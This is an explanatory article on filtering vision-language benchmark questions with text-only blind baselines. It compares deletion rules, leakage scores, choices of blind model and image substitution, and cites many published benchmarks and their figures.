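# Filtering benchmark questions with a blind baseline

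## What a blind baseline is and why benchmarks need one

Blind filtering is a method for cleaning AI benchmarks that are meant to require an image, a video or some other input besides the text of the question. A model can answer many questions in these benchmarks from the text alone, and a correct answer to one of them is poor evidence that the model can interpret images. To find these questions, researchers run the model with the image and a text-only counterpart without it. The text-only run is the blind baseline. Researchers then delete the questions that both models answer correctly or, in close variants, every question that the text-only model answers correctly. Most of the evidence about the method comes from image and video question answering, though parts of it go back to research on text.

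A question-answering benchmark is a fixed collection of items. Each item consists of a question with its image or other input, any answer options, and a reference answer that counts as correct. A program compares the model's answers with the reference answers, and the share that match is the model's accuracy. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *VQA*, which proposed visual question answering as a task, that short answers and fixed options make this easy to automate. A second language model often grades longer answers.

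A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with k options is right 1/k of the time. This chance rate is 50% for yes/no questions and 25% for questions with four options, while for free-form answers it is close to zero. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on a yes/no benchmark, but it is twice the chance rate on a four-option one.

Most of the models under test are vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a projection step maps these into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and generates an answer. Nothing in this design forces the answer to depend on the image. If the image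 vectors are missing, the language model still receives the question and will usually answer it.

To run a blind baseline, an evaluator withholds one part of the input and scores a model on the rest. In visual benchmarks, the withheld part is the image. The full model receives everything in the item. Its blind twin receives only the text, and may be the same model without the image, the language model inside it, or another text-only model. The blind twin's accuracy is the blind score, and the full model's accuracy minus the blind score is the visual gain. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the older method, in which the evaluator chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from the training and test sets, and then trains and tests a new model on what remains. With current models, evaluators often skip the training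 and send the question without its image.

### How a model can be right without the image

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. For example, an invented item might pair a photograph of a woman on a court with the question "What sport is the woman playing?" and the options tennis, baseball, soccer and surfing. If the question mentioned "the woman with the tennis racket", the wording would contain the answer. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports a real example of this, "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" If the question instead mentioned "the woman at Roland Garros", a large language model could answer from world knowledge, because the name of that tennis tournament appears in any such model's training text.

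With the original neutral wording, "tennis" may still be the best guess. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that it was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in the first large visual question answering dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a video benchmark of spatial reasoning. In another benchmark's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object 60 times out of 64.

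The last route is contamination, the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. A model that has trained on the tennis item can reproduce the reference answer from memory, however carefully the author worded the question. Contamination is hard to establish from outside. The 2024 paper with the "round dirt circle" example reports that the vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level exam questions. That was 17.9 points higher than its underlying language model, and the paper attributes the difference to items that leaked into the multimodal training data. But the same language model's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when the prompt included two example questions with answers, so about half of the gap could come from learning the answer format.

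A blind score doesn't distinguish between these routes. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) observe in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of language benchmarks, that a score above chance suggests the data contains usable cues but doesn't identify them, and that a score near chance doesn't guarantee there are none.

### Earlier blind baselines

Visual question answering had question-only baselines almost from the start. On the original dataset, Goyal and colleagues measured 48.2% for a model that received only the question, against 54.4%, 57.1% and 60.4% for three full models, so the image added about 12 points for the best of them. The question-only model did this well partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. For questions starting "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored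 87%. To counter this, Goyal and colleagues paired questions with a second, similar image for which the answer was different.

In reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage, the equivalent test removes the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tried this on several popular datasets by randomizing either the passages or the questions. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, a question-only model scored 55.7%, slightly above the 52.5% scored by the same architecture with the story. SQuAD questions, whose answers are stretches of text from the passage, depended much more on the passage. Without it, exact-match accuracy fell from 70.7% to 0.6%. Kaushik and Lipton urged dataset creators to report such figures routinely.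 They suspected that publishing incentives discouraged this, because an unflattering baseline makes a new dataset harder to get past reviewers.

The closest ancestor of blind filtering comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a standard dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier could do this because the workers' word choices varied with the label. Words such as "nobody" and "never"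 indicated contradictions, vague words such as "outdoors" indicated hypotheses that followed from the premise, and added purposes ("to catch a stick") indicated neutral ones. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six.

Gururangan and colleagues then used the classifier to split the test set into an Easy set, containing the items it labelled correctly, and a Hard set, containing the rest. Three strong models that read both sentences each scored more than 20 points lower on the Hard items than on the Easy ones. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard.

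Feng and colleagues explain that proofreading would not have caught the problem because people examine items one at a time, and each SNLI item looks sound by itself. The pattern appears only across thousands of items, where a trained model can find it. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on datasets that language models wrote.

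### How much current models score without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four frontier models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, three general and three medical. Each model answered every benchmark twice under the same instructions, once with the images or video frames and once without them, and was not told that they were missing. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99% by benchmark, with the medical ones at the upper end.

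These percentages are the blind score divided by the full model's accuracy, a ratio that Asadi and colleagues call the mirage score. Lucky guesses count as retained ability in this ratio. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A blind model that guessed at random would score about 50% there, and since no full model can exceed 100%, the ratio could hardly fall below one half. If the full model's accuracy were 70%, the ratio would be 71%, which is inside the headline range, even though the blind model had used nothing from the text.

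Subtracting the chance rate from both scores removes this effect. Suppose a model has the answer to a share p of the items and guesses on the rest at chance rate c. Its accuracy is then p + (1 − p)c, which gives p = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the blind model's p by the full model's p leaves

(blind score − c) / (full accuracy − c).

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies this formula to a small vision-language model. The raw ratios for two benchmarks are similar, at 0.83 for BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 for the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. The correction lowers them to 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

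Asadi and colleagues also report the number of correct blind answers for three models on three of their benchmarks, so the same correction can be applied to those results. The table assumes four options per question for MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, and five for the other two benchmarks, which cover medicine and microscopy.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Blind score | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
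|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
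| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The average ratio in these nine cases drops from 63% to 47%, which is still a lot of accuracy for models without images. The two raw ratios below one half seem to conflict with the paper's statement that blind accuracy exceeded the visual gain in every pairing of model and benchmark. The counts come from the paper's filtering experiment, which may have used separate runs.

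Other benchmarks give very different results, so a blind score from one is little guide to the next. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, sent the questions of 18 benchmarks to five models without the images and found average blind scores of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged about 36% with images and 21% without. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, by Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), six small open models scored between 40 and 69% with images and between 5 and 9% without. The questions came from existing benchmarks, including AI2D, so the low scores may be partly due to the size of the models and the use of a language model as judge. Model size cannot explain the low blind score in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, where GPT-6 Astra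 scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured visual gains from 1.2 to 77.3 points across the ten domains of a single collection.

### One score for the benchmark, or a verdict on each item

Many researchers report a blind baseline but leave the benchmark unchanged. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, reports one run without the images and another without the questions to show how much each is needed. Readers can then compare the model's accuracy with the full input to a more demanding baseline than chance.

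Filtering uses the same runs to decide which items to keep. After measuring the blind scores of whole benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues deleted each item on which the five models' average blind accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no items. This removed 9,465 of 23,250 items, or 40.7%. Deleting items can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues noted that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

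Judging a single question also takes stronger evidence than estimating an average. Across a whole benchmark, lucky guesses succeed at about the chance rate, which is easy to subtract, but a single correct blind answer may be just luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra attempted all 522 tasks three times without the images and videos. It passed 67 at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts.

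## The filtering rule and the argument for it

A blind filter works from two answers to each item, one from the full model and one from its blind twin. Each answer is right or wrong, so every item falls into one of four groups. For an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, the counts might be:

| | Blind twin correct | Blind twin wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model correct | 400 | 300 | 700 |
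| Full model wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The full model scores 70% and the blind twin 45%, so the visual gain is 25 points. The 400 items that both models answer correctly count towards both scores and cancel out in the subtraction. The gain therefore depends only on the items that just one model answers correctly. There are 300 of these for the full model and 50 for the blind twin, which gives (300 − 50)/1,000 = 25%.

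The two scores alone don't determine the table. With scores of 70% and 45%, the number of items that both models answer correctly could be anywhere from 150 to 450. An evaluator needs both models' results on each item to filter the benchmark.

*DatBench* (2026), which cleans 33 existing vision-language datasets, gives two examples of questions that models answer correctly without the image: "What color is the toilet?" and one about the number of stages in a mosquito's development. Most full models would presumably get them right too. *VisNec* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for selecting training data, includes a typical item that only the full model can answer correctly. The item asks for a description of whatever lies inside a region given by coordinates, which nobody can work out from the text.

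Cases like the 50 items that only the blind twin answers correctly do occur. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered without the visual input that a puck had passed someone on his left side, but got the question wrong on all three attempts with the visual input. Wrong reference answers can also produce such cases. Dong and colleagues show a training example in which the reference answer to "Is it outdoors?" is "Yes", although the image shows a room with furniture and walls. A blind model that guessed "yes" would get credit, while a full model that read the image correctly would not. The last group, which neither model answers correctly, contains both hard questions and defective ones.

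### Two ways to delete items

Under the joint rule, the evaluator deletes the items that both models answer correctly. Under the blind-only rule, the evaluator deletes every item that the blind twin answers correctly, whatever the full model does. Applied to the example, the two rules give these results:

| | Items left | Full model | Blind twin | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 25.0 points |
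| Joint rule | 600 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 41.7 points |
| Blind-only rule | 550 | 54.5% | 0.0% | 54.5 points |

With the joint rule, the full model leads by 250 correct answers both before filtering (700 − 450) and afterwards (300 − 50). The gain rises from 25 to 41.7 points only because the evaluator divides 250 by 600 instead of 1,000. Anyone with the original table could have calculated the new figures, so for this pair of models the filter adds no information.

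For the same reason, the joint rule cannot turn a negative gain into a positive one. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento et al., 2026) reports negative gains on MM-AU, a benchmark of questions about videos of traffic accidents. One model, InternVL 3.5 8B, scored 60.3% without the video and 50.9% with it. The joint rule would widen this deficit in percentage points, because the difference in the number of correct answers would stay the same while the number of items fell.

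The blind-only rule also changes the difference. It deletes the 50 items that the full model got wrong and the blind twin got right, so the full model's lead rises from 250 to 300. Adding the image may have hurt the model on those items. If an evaluator applied the rule to InternVL 3.5 8B on MM-AU, the blind score would drop to zero and the gain could no longer be negative. A reader who saw only the filtered results would not learn that the video had lowered the model's accuracy.

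The rule guarantees a blind score of zero, so that score is not a finding either. Softer versions of the rule have a similar effect. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a filter that discards a video question only if the model answers it correctly without the video in three runs, with the options in a different order each time. On the remaining questions, the same model's blind score was 19.3%, below chance. The paper attributes this to how the filter was constructed.

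Filtering produces new information when the evaluator scores other models on the remaining questions. In the same paper, the other model was the one used for filtering after standard fine-tuning, and its blind score on one filtered test set rose to about twice the chance rate. The filter had already removed the questions that the original model could reliably answer blind, so the paper concludes that fine-tuning taught the model new text shortcuts.

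Results on VSI-Bench, a video benchmark of spatial reasoning, show that a filter can have a different effect on a model that was not used to define it. Brown and colleagues deleted 2,768 of the benchmark's 5,130 questions with hand-written filters aimed at questions that a blind model could exploit. For a fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, the gain from seeing the video rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting the same share of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. But the gain in number of correct answers, counting partial credit on numerical questions, fell from about 636 to about 394. The deleted questions had contributed the other 240 or so, a gain of nearly 9 points on those questions, so the filter removed many questions on which the video helped this model.

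### Which rule published filters use

Published filters almost always use some form of the blind-only rule. In the simplest version, *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark about videos that present data, gave Gemini-3-Flash each question and its options once, without frames, subtitles or audio, and dropped the questions it answered correctly. For *CausalVQA*, Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of each question about cause and effect in videos, with the wrong options reworded and the order changed. They deleted the roughly 39% of questions for which a text-only Llama model answered both versions correctly. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a similar filter for questions about audio recordings.

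Other designers pool the answers of a panel of blind models. They differ mainly in how many correct answers it takes to delete an item. *CodecCap* (2026) deletes an item if either of two models answers it correctly, while *CapMem* (2026) requires correct answers from three out of four. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* used eight text-only models to filter items for the MMStar benchmark and excluded any item that more than two of them answered correctly. This reduced the number of items from 22,401 to 11,607, from which human reviewers chose 1,500. Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, B-Clean, which runs every model in a comparison without images and deletes any item that at least one of them answers correctly.

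Convenience may be one reason the blind-only rule is popular. A designer can apply it to newly written questions before running any model on images or video, and text-only runs take little compute. The joint rule also requires a full model's answers.

No published benchmark seems to use the strict joint rule, though several filters come close to it. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies two separate tests to 43 benchmarks. The first removes items that every full model answers correctly, and the second removes items on which the average blind score is at least two thirds. Together they remove 115,916 of 386,324 items, or 30%, but only 11,247 items fail both tests, so a rule that required both conditions would have removed about 3%. The overlap is small partly because a single mistake by any full model is enough for an item to pass the first test, and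 because eight of the benchmarks went through only that test.

*MoGround* (2026) also filters by combinations of outcomes. Its verification step runs a model on each question with the image alone, with a caption alone and with both, and drops items whose three answers don't fit the pattern expected when only one of the two sources is informative. Korkut and colleagues replace the yes/no decision with a continuous score that combines blind success with the effect of adding the video.

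Other designers remove items based on the full model's result. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) describes a filter that removes questions answerable without the video, then those that Gemini 2.5 Flash gets wrong when given the relevant clip. Together with other checks, this filter left 5,907 of 67,370 candidate questions. In the table's example, it would keep only the 300 items that the full model alone answers correctly, so the full model would score 100% and the blind twin 0%. *M³-Verse* (2025) instead removes questions that a small full model consistently answers correctly, because they are too easy. In the same example, that rule would leave a different 300 items, on which the full model would score zero. The same pair of models can therefore get almost any score on a filtered benchmark, depending on which groups of items the designer removes.

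### The argument for deletion

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* argues that a good item should force a model to interpret the image, and that an item which doesn't do so tests only the language model inside. The full argument for filtering has four premises:

1. The purpose of the benchmark is to measure how well a model uses the image.
2. A correct blind answer shows that the image was not needed.
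3. Items that don't need the image reward language ability.
4. Without these items, the benchmark is a better measure of vision.

The first premise is not true of every benchmark that contains images. *VMMU* (2025) presents Vietnamese exam questions on which models averaged 51.5% without the images. The paper argues that this is to be expected of an exam, where candidates use their knowledge of the subject, rule out implausible options and sometimes guess. It attributes 77.8% of Gemini-3-Pro's responses without images to knowledge and the elimination of options. If a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model would do in the exam, questions that models can answer without the images belong in it. This objection is weaker when someone cites the score as evidence of visual ability.

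The second premise fails when the model guesses the correct answer at random. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that a model chose the right option without the image while giving the four options nearly equal probabilities (28.3%, 24.1%, 26.8% and 20.8%). A model's explanation does not always reveal a guess. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, one question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Without the visual input, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no and explained that the director was too far away, which it had no means of knowing.

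Even when a correct blind answer is not luck, it is evidence only about one model's abilities. Smaller models and most people may still need the image to answer a question that a large language model can answer from memory.

*DatBench* supports the third premise by arguing that models with better language components can appear to be better vision models because they are better at guessing answers from context, and that this can hide improvements in how models process images. This is a strong reason to worry about items that only some models can answer blind, but a weaker reason to remove items that every model can answer blind, because those raise all scores equally. The premise also doesn't establish how the full model reached its answer, since it may have read the image correctly even though the text would have been enough.

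The fourth premise does not account for the weight that the remaining items gain when others are removed. In the example, both models fail the same 250 of the 1,000 items. These make up 25% of the original benchmark, but 41.7% after the joint rule and 45.5% after the blind-only rule. If some of them have wrong reference answers or unreadable images, those defects have 1.7 to 1.8 times as much weight after filtering.

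Designers often add a second filter for this reason. *DatBench* collected the items that all its full models got wrong and had GPT-5.2 check them against the reference answers. This stage removed 42% of the items in the spatial reasoning category, mostly because the image resolution was too low. Foss and colleagues followed their blind filter with a human review that removed another 2,306 items, or 53%. The reasons included wrong answers and questions that still did not require the video.

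### Deleting items or reporting the gain

The simplest alternative to deletion is to keep every item and report the scores with and without the image, as *Humanity's Sixth Sense* does, so that readers can see the visual gain. For a single model, the two approaches are closer than they look. The largest gain a model can achieve is 100% minus its blind score, so one can express the actual gain as a share of that maximum:

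(full accuracy − blind score) / (1 − blind score).

In the example, the full model's share of the possible gain is 25/55 (250/550), or 45.5%, and its score under the blind-only rule is 300/550, or 54.5%. Both are fractions of the 550 items that the blind twin got wrong. They differ by 9.1 points because the 50 items that only the blind twin answered correctly are subtracted only in the first figure. So when the same model supplies both sets of answers, its score after blind-only filtering is its share of the possible gain without the losses subtracted.

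The approaches differ when an evaluator compares several models. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark in cell biology, reports results on a sample of 300 questions with six options each. GPT-5.6-sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 23.0% with them and 24.0% without. Deleting every question that GPT-5.6-sol answered correctly without the images would remove about a third of the sample, including questions that the smaller model could not answer from the text. Reporting the visual gain accounts for each model's own blind score, but the evaluator has to run every model twice.

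The raw gain also puts models with strong language abilities at a disadvantage. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of items from the image. The first can also answer 20% of items from the text alone, and the second 50%. If the two abilities are independent, the first model scores 68% with the image and 20% without it, and the second scores 80% and 50%. The gains are 48 and 30 points, although the models are equally good at using images. Dividing by the largest possible gain gives 60% for both. Deletion also avoids the problem here, provided the evaluator removes every item that either model can answer blind.

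A more practical difficulty is that the gain depends on how a model behaves without an image. On MMStar, the high-resolution version of GPT-4V scored 57.1% with a gain of 43.6 points, and InternLM-XComposer2 scored 55.4% with a gain of 28.1. Their blind scores were therefore 13.5% and 27.3%, while the chance rate was 24.6%. Because GPT-4V scored so far below chance without images, the difference in gains overstates how much better it used them. Had it guessed at random without an image, its gain would have been 32.5 points, and its lead in gain would have fallen from 15.5 points to 4.4. Refusals are a likely cause of GPT-4V's low blind score, since they may also have lowered the scores of some text-only models, according to the paper.

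*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports an extreme case, in which GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions when it had no image. The paper excludes empty responses, so it calculates the model's gain from 805 of 4,751 questions. Refusals also distort which questions are deleted, because a question that the blind model declines to answer stays in the benchmark even if its text reveals the answer.

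Deletion produces a fixed set of items on which anyone can test a new model with a single run, but it leaves a smaller and different benchmark. In the 1,000-item example, the blind-only rule reduces the benchmark to 550 items, which increases the 95% margin of error on the full model's score from about 2.8 points to 4.2. Real filters can remove a much larger share. Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean to MicroVQA, the microscopy benchmark, and were left with 240 of its 1,042 questions.

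Deletion can also change what the benchmark covers, because shortcuts are more common in some types of question than in others. Brown and colleagues filtered out 85.7% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Keeping the full benchmark and publishing both answers to every item avoids this loss and still lets other researchers apply whichever deletion rule they prefer.

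## Which model serves as the blind twin, and how it is asked

Both deletion rules and the visual gain depend on the blind twin's answers. Some designers get these answers by running the full model again without the image. Others use the language model that the full model was built from, an unrelated text-only model, or a judge model that decides whether the text alone would be enough. Designers must also choose what to replace the image with and whether to tell the model that the image is missing. Any one of these choices can change a blind score by more than 15 points.

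### The full model without its image

Running the same model with and without the image gives the cleanest estimate of what the image contributes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* did this with GPT-6 Astra, removing only the images and videos and keeping the prompt, grading criteria and grader the same. Apart from random variation, only the visual input can explain the difference between the two scores. The blind twin can also use every shortcut the full model has learned, including answers memorised from image-question pairs in its training data.

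The main weakness of a blind twin is that it may refuse to answer. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can combine several views of a scene, counted refusals when four open models received no images. Three never refused, but the fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions and 21 of 700 counting questions. If Gemma were the blind twin, the filter would therefore keep nearly all the spatial questions.

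### The backbone, and the leakage score

The language model inside a vision-language model, before any multimodal training, is called its backbone. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* uses it to add a third score to the usual two. S_v is the full model's accuracy with images, S_wv is its accuracy without them, and S_t is the backbone's accuracy. The paper then calculates

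multi-modal gain = S_v − S_wv

multi-modal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t).

The first formula gives the visual gain. The second measures how much the full model, run without images, outperforms its backbone, which the paper takes as a sign that benchmark items were in the multimodal training data.

On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without them, and its backbone scored 25.7%. The images therefore added 1.2 points during the test, which is the gain, and the leakage is 17.9 points. An evaluator who used the backbone as the blind twin would report a gain of 19.1 points, because that comparison also counts everything the model learned in multimodal training, whether or not it was related to vision.

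The choice of blind model also affects filtering. A blind-only filter based on the backbone would delete 25.7% of the questions. The remaining questions would include at least 17.9% of the original benchmark that Sphinx-X-MoE could answer without images.

Besides leakage, a backbone might score lower because it refuses to answer, or answers in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. The paper tested the backbones again with two worked examples in the prompt, which it says reduces both problems. The table uses those results to recalculate the leakage of the two models with the highest averages on six existing benchmarks. SEED is a benchmark of natural images.

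| Full model | Benchmark | Blind score | Backbone, no examples | Backbone, two examples | Leakage, no examples | Leakage, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE | MMMU | 43.6% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | SEED | 39.9% | 13.5% | 35.8% | 26.4 | 4.1 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | Average of six | 43.7% | 29.5% | 38.7% | 14.2 | 5.0 |
| Monkey-Chat | MMMU | 32.4% | 19.8% | 30.6% | 12.6 | 1.8 |
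| Monkey-Chat | SEED | 36.1% | 7.6% | 32.6% | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| Monkey-Chat | Average of six | 39.5% | 25.3% | 35.4% | 14.2 | 4.1 |

On average, about two thirds of the apparent leakage disappears. The SEED results are the clearest sign of a problem with the answers themselves, because both backbones scored far below the 24.3% chance rate until they saw examples. The recalculation may understate leakage, since the full models received no examples and might also have improved with them. The remaining leakage need not come from memorised benchmark items, because multimodal training can also teach a model facts and common answer patterns that help with new questions.

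The same issue affects comparisons between benchmarks. MMStar had the lowest average leakage, at 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 to 11.1 for the other six benchmarks. But the backbones received two examples on MMStar and none on the others, so the prompts may account for part of the difference.

The formula also hides cases in which the full model does worse than its backbone, because it sets leakage to zero in those cases. Without usable images, GeminiPro-Vision scored 39.4% on MMMU, 3.5 points below the language model the paper pairs it with. Some items could still have leaked if other effects of the training lowered the score by more than the leaked items raised it.

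### Unrelated text-only models and judges

A text-only model from another developer is easy to run and hasn't been trained to expect an image. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three video benchmarks without the videos. GPT-OSS-120B, which cannot process images, averaged 45.4%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 44.1%.

However, the strongest vision-language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, averaged 60.9%. The difference was largest on VideoMMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos, where Gemini scored 61.1% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 37.9%. If a designer filtered VideoMMMU with GPT-OSS-120B, the questions left would include some that Gemini answered correctly without the video. These would be at least 23.2% of the original questions and more than a third of the filtered benchmark. Some of Gemini's correct answers would be lucky guesses, but the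 chance rate is only 9.8%.

A judge model reads the text of a question and decides whether someone could answer it without the image, but does not have to answer it itself. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to build a benchmark of memory in long conversations that include images. GPT-5.1 read each question without the conversation and removed those it considered answerable from general knowledge. The researchers later tested two models on the 634 questions whose evidence included images. When they removed those images but kept the written evidence, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 1.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 89.4% to 1.9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The judge was only partly responsible for this result, because the question-writing procedure had already replaced names in the text with phrases such as "the bridge shown in" the image, and people reviewed the questions afterwards.

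The result was less clear for *M³-Verse*, a benchmark about changes between two videos of the same scene. *M³-Verse* used a language model to discard questions answerable from common sense or from the wording. Six text-only Qwen3 models then scored between 20.4% and 34.4% on the finished benchmark, where the chance rate is 24.1%. The best of them did slightly better than Video-R1-7B, which was given the videos and scored 33.4%.

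Like a human proofreader, a judge that reads one question at a time will miss patterns that appear only across many questions. A model trained on the benchmark's own text is more likely to find them. The judge may also fail to recognise a question whose answer another model has memorised, but it won't delete a question because of a lucky guess.

### Removing the image or replacing it

With most open models, evaluators can simply leave out the image. Some systems don't run properly without one, and *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* replaced the images with plain grey ones for GeminiPro-Vision and CogVLM-Chat. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) filtered questions about the people, places and species in photographs by replacing each photograph with a white canvas. They deleted a question if any of four models still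 answered it correctly. This filter and the removal of yes/no and either/or questions reduced the set from 10,700 questions to 6,979.

Blank images alone do not seem to disturb models much. *TokenSwap* (2026) added white images to questions that could be answered from their text alone, and all nine models scored within one point of their text-only accuracy. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced missing images with black or white ones, which mostly gave LLaVA, an open vision-language model, little or no advantage over text alone and sometimes lowered its accuracy.

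A blank image can affect whether a model answers. The questions in *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) come in pairs that have the same text but different images and opposite answers, A and B. A blind model that gives the same valid answer both times is right once per pair, so it scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 50% with a grey image. With no image, it never gave a valid A or B on the basic version of the questions, so its blind score was zero. Its visual gain was 65.6 points when the evaluators removed the image and 15.6 points when they replaced it with a grey one.

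Another option is to show the model an unrelated image. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) compared all three methods on a task about possessive words:

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 34.4% | 27.3% | 21.1% |
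| InternVL2.5-4B-MPO | 0.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |

No method of withholding the image gives consistently higher scores across models. GPT-4o did best with no image and Llama-4-Scout with an unrelated one, while Ovis2-8B fell from 48.4% to zero when given any substitute. A score of zero may mean that the model gave no usable answers.

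An unrelated image is a poor test of whether the text is sufficient. A model that reads the wrong image carefully may answer incorrectly because of it, even if it could have answered from the text alone. The low score shows that the image influences the model, but anyone filtering by that score would wrongly conclude that the question needs an image. The substitute may also happen to contain the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues used blank images, wrong images of the same type and wrong images of other types. When they checked for this problem, they found 2 plausible cases among 3,000 substitutes of the same type.

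### Telling the model that the image is missing

Evaluators also differ in what they tell the blind model. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* removed the image and left the prompt unchanged. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) told models that no image was available and that they should use only the question and options.

To test how much this matters, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA without images, using two prompts. The unchanged prompt was the one for ordinary testing, which for MMMU-Pro included the instruction to answer "based on the provided image(s)". The guess prompt added a statement that the image had been removed, and instructions to take a best guess and write down the reason for it.

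GPT-5.1 scored lower with the guess prompt than with the unchanged prompt on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the unchanged prompt gave higher accuracy in 23, lower in 5 and the same in 2. If the prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 experiments. In every category of the other two benchmarks, the unchanged prompt did about as well as the guess prompt or better.

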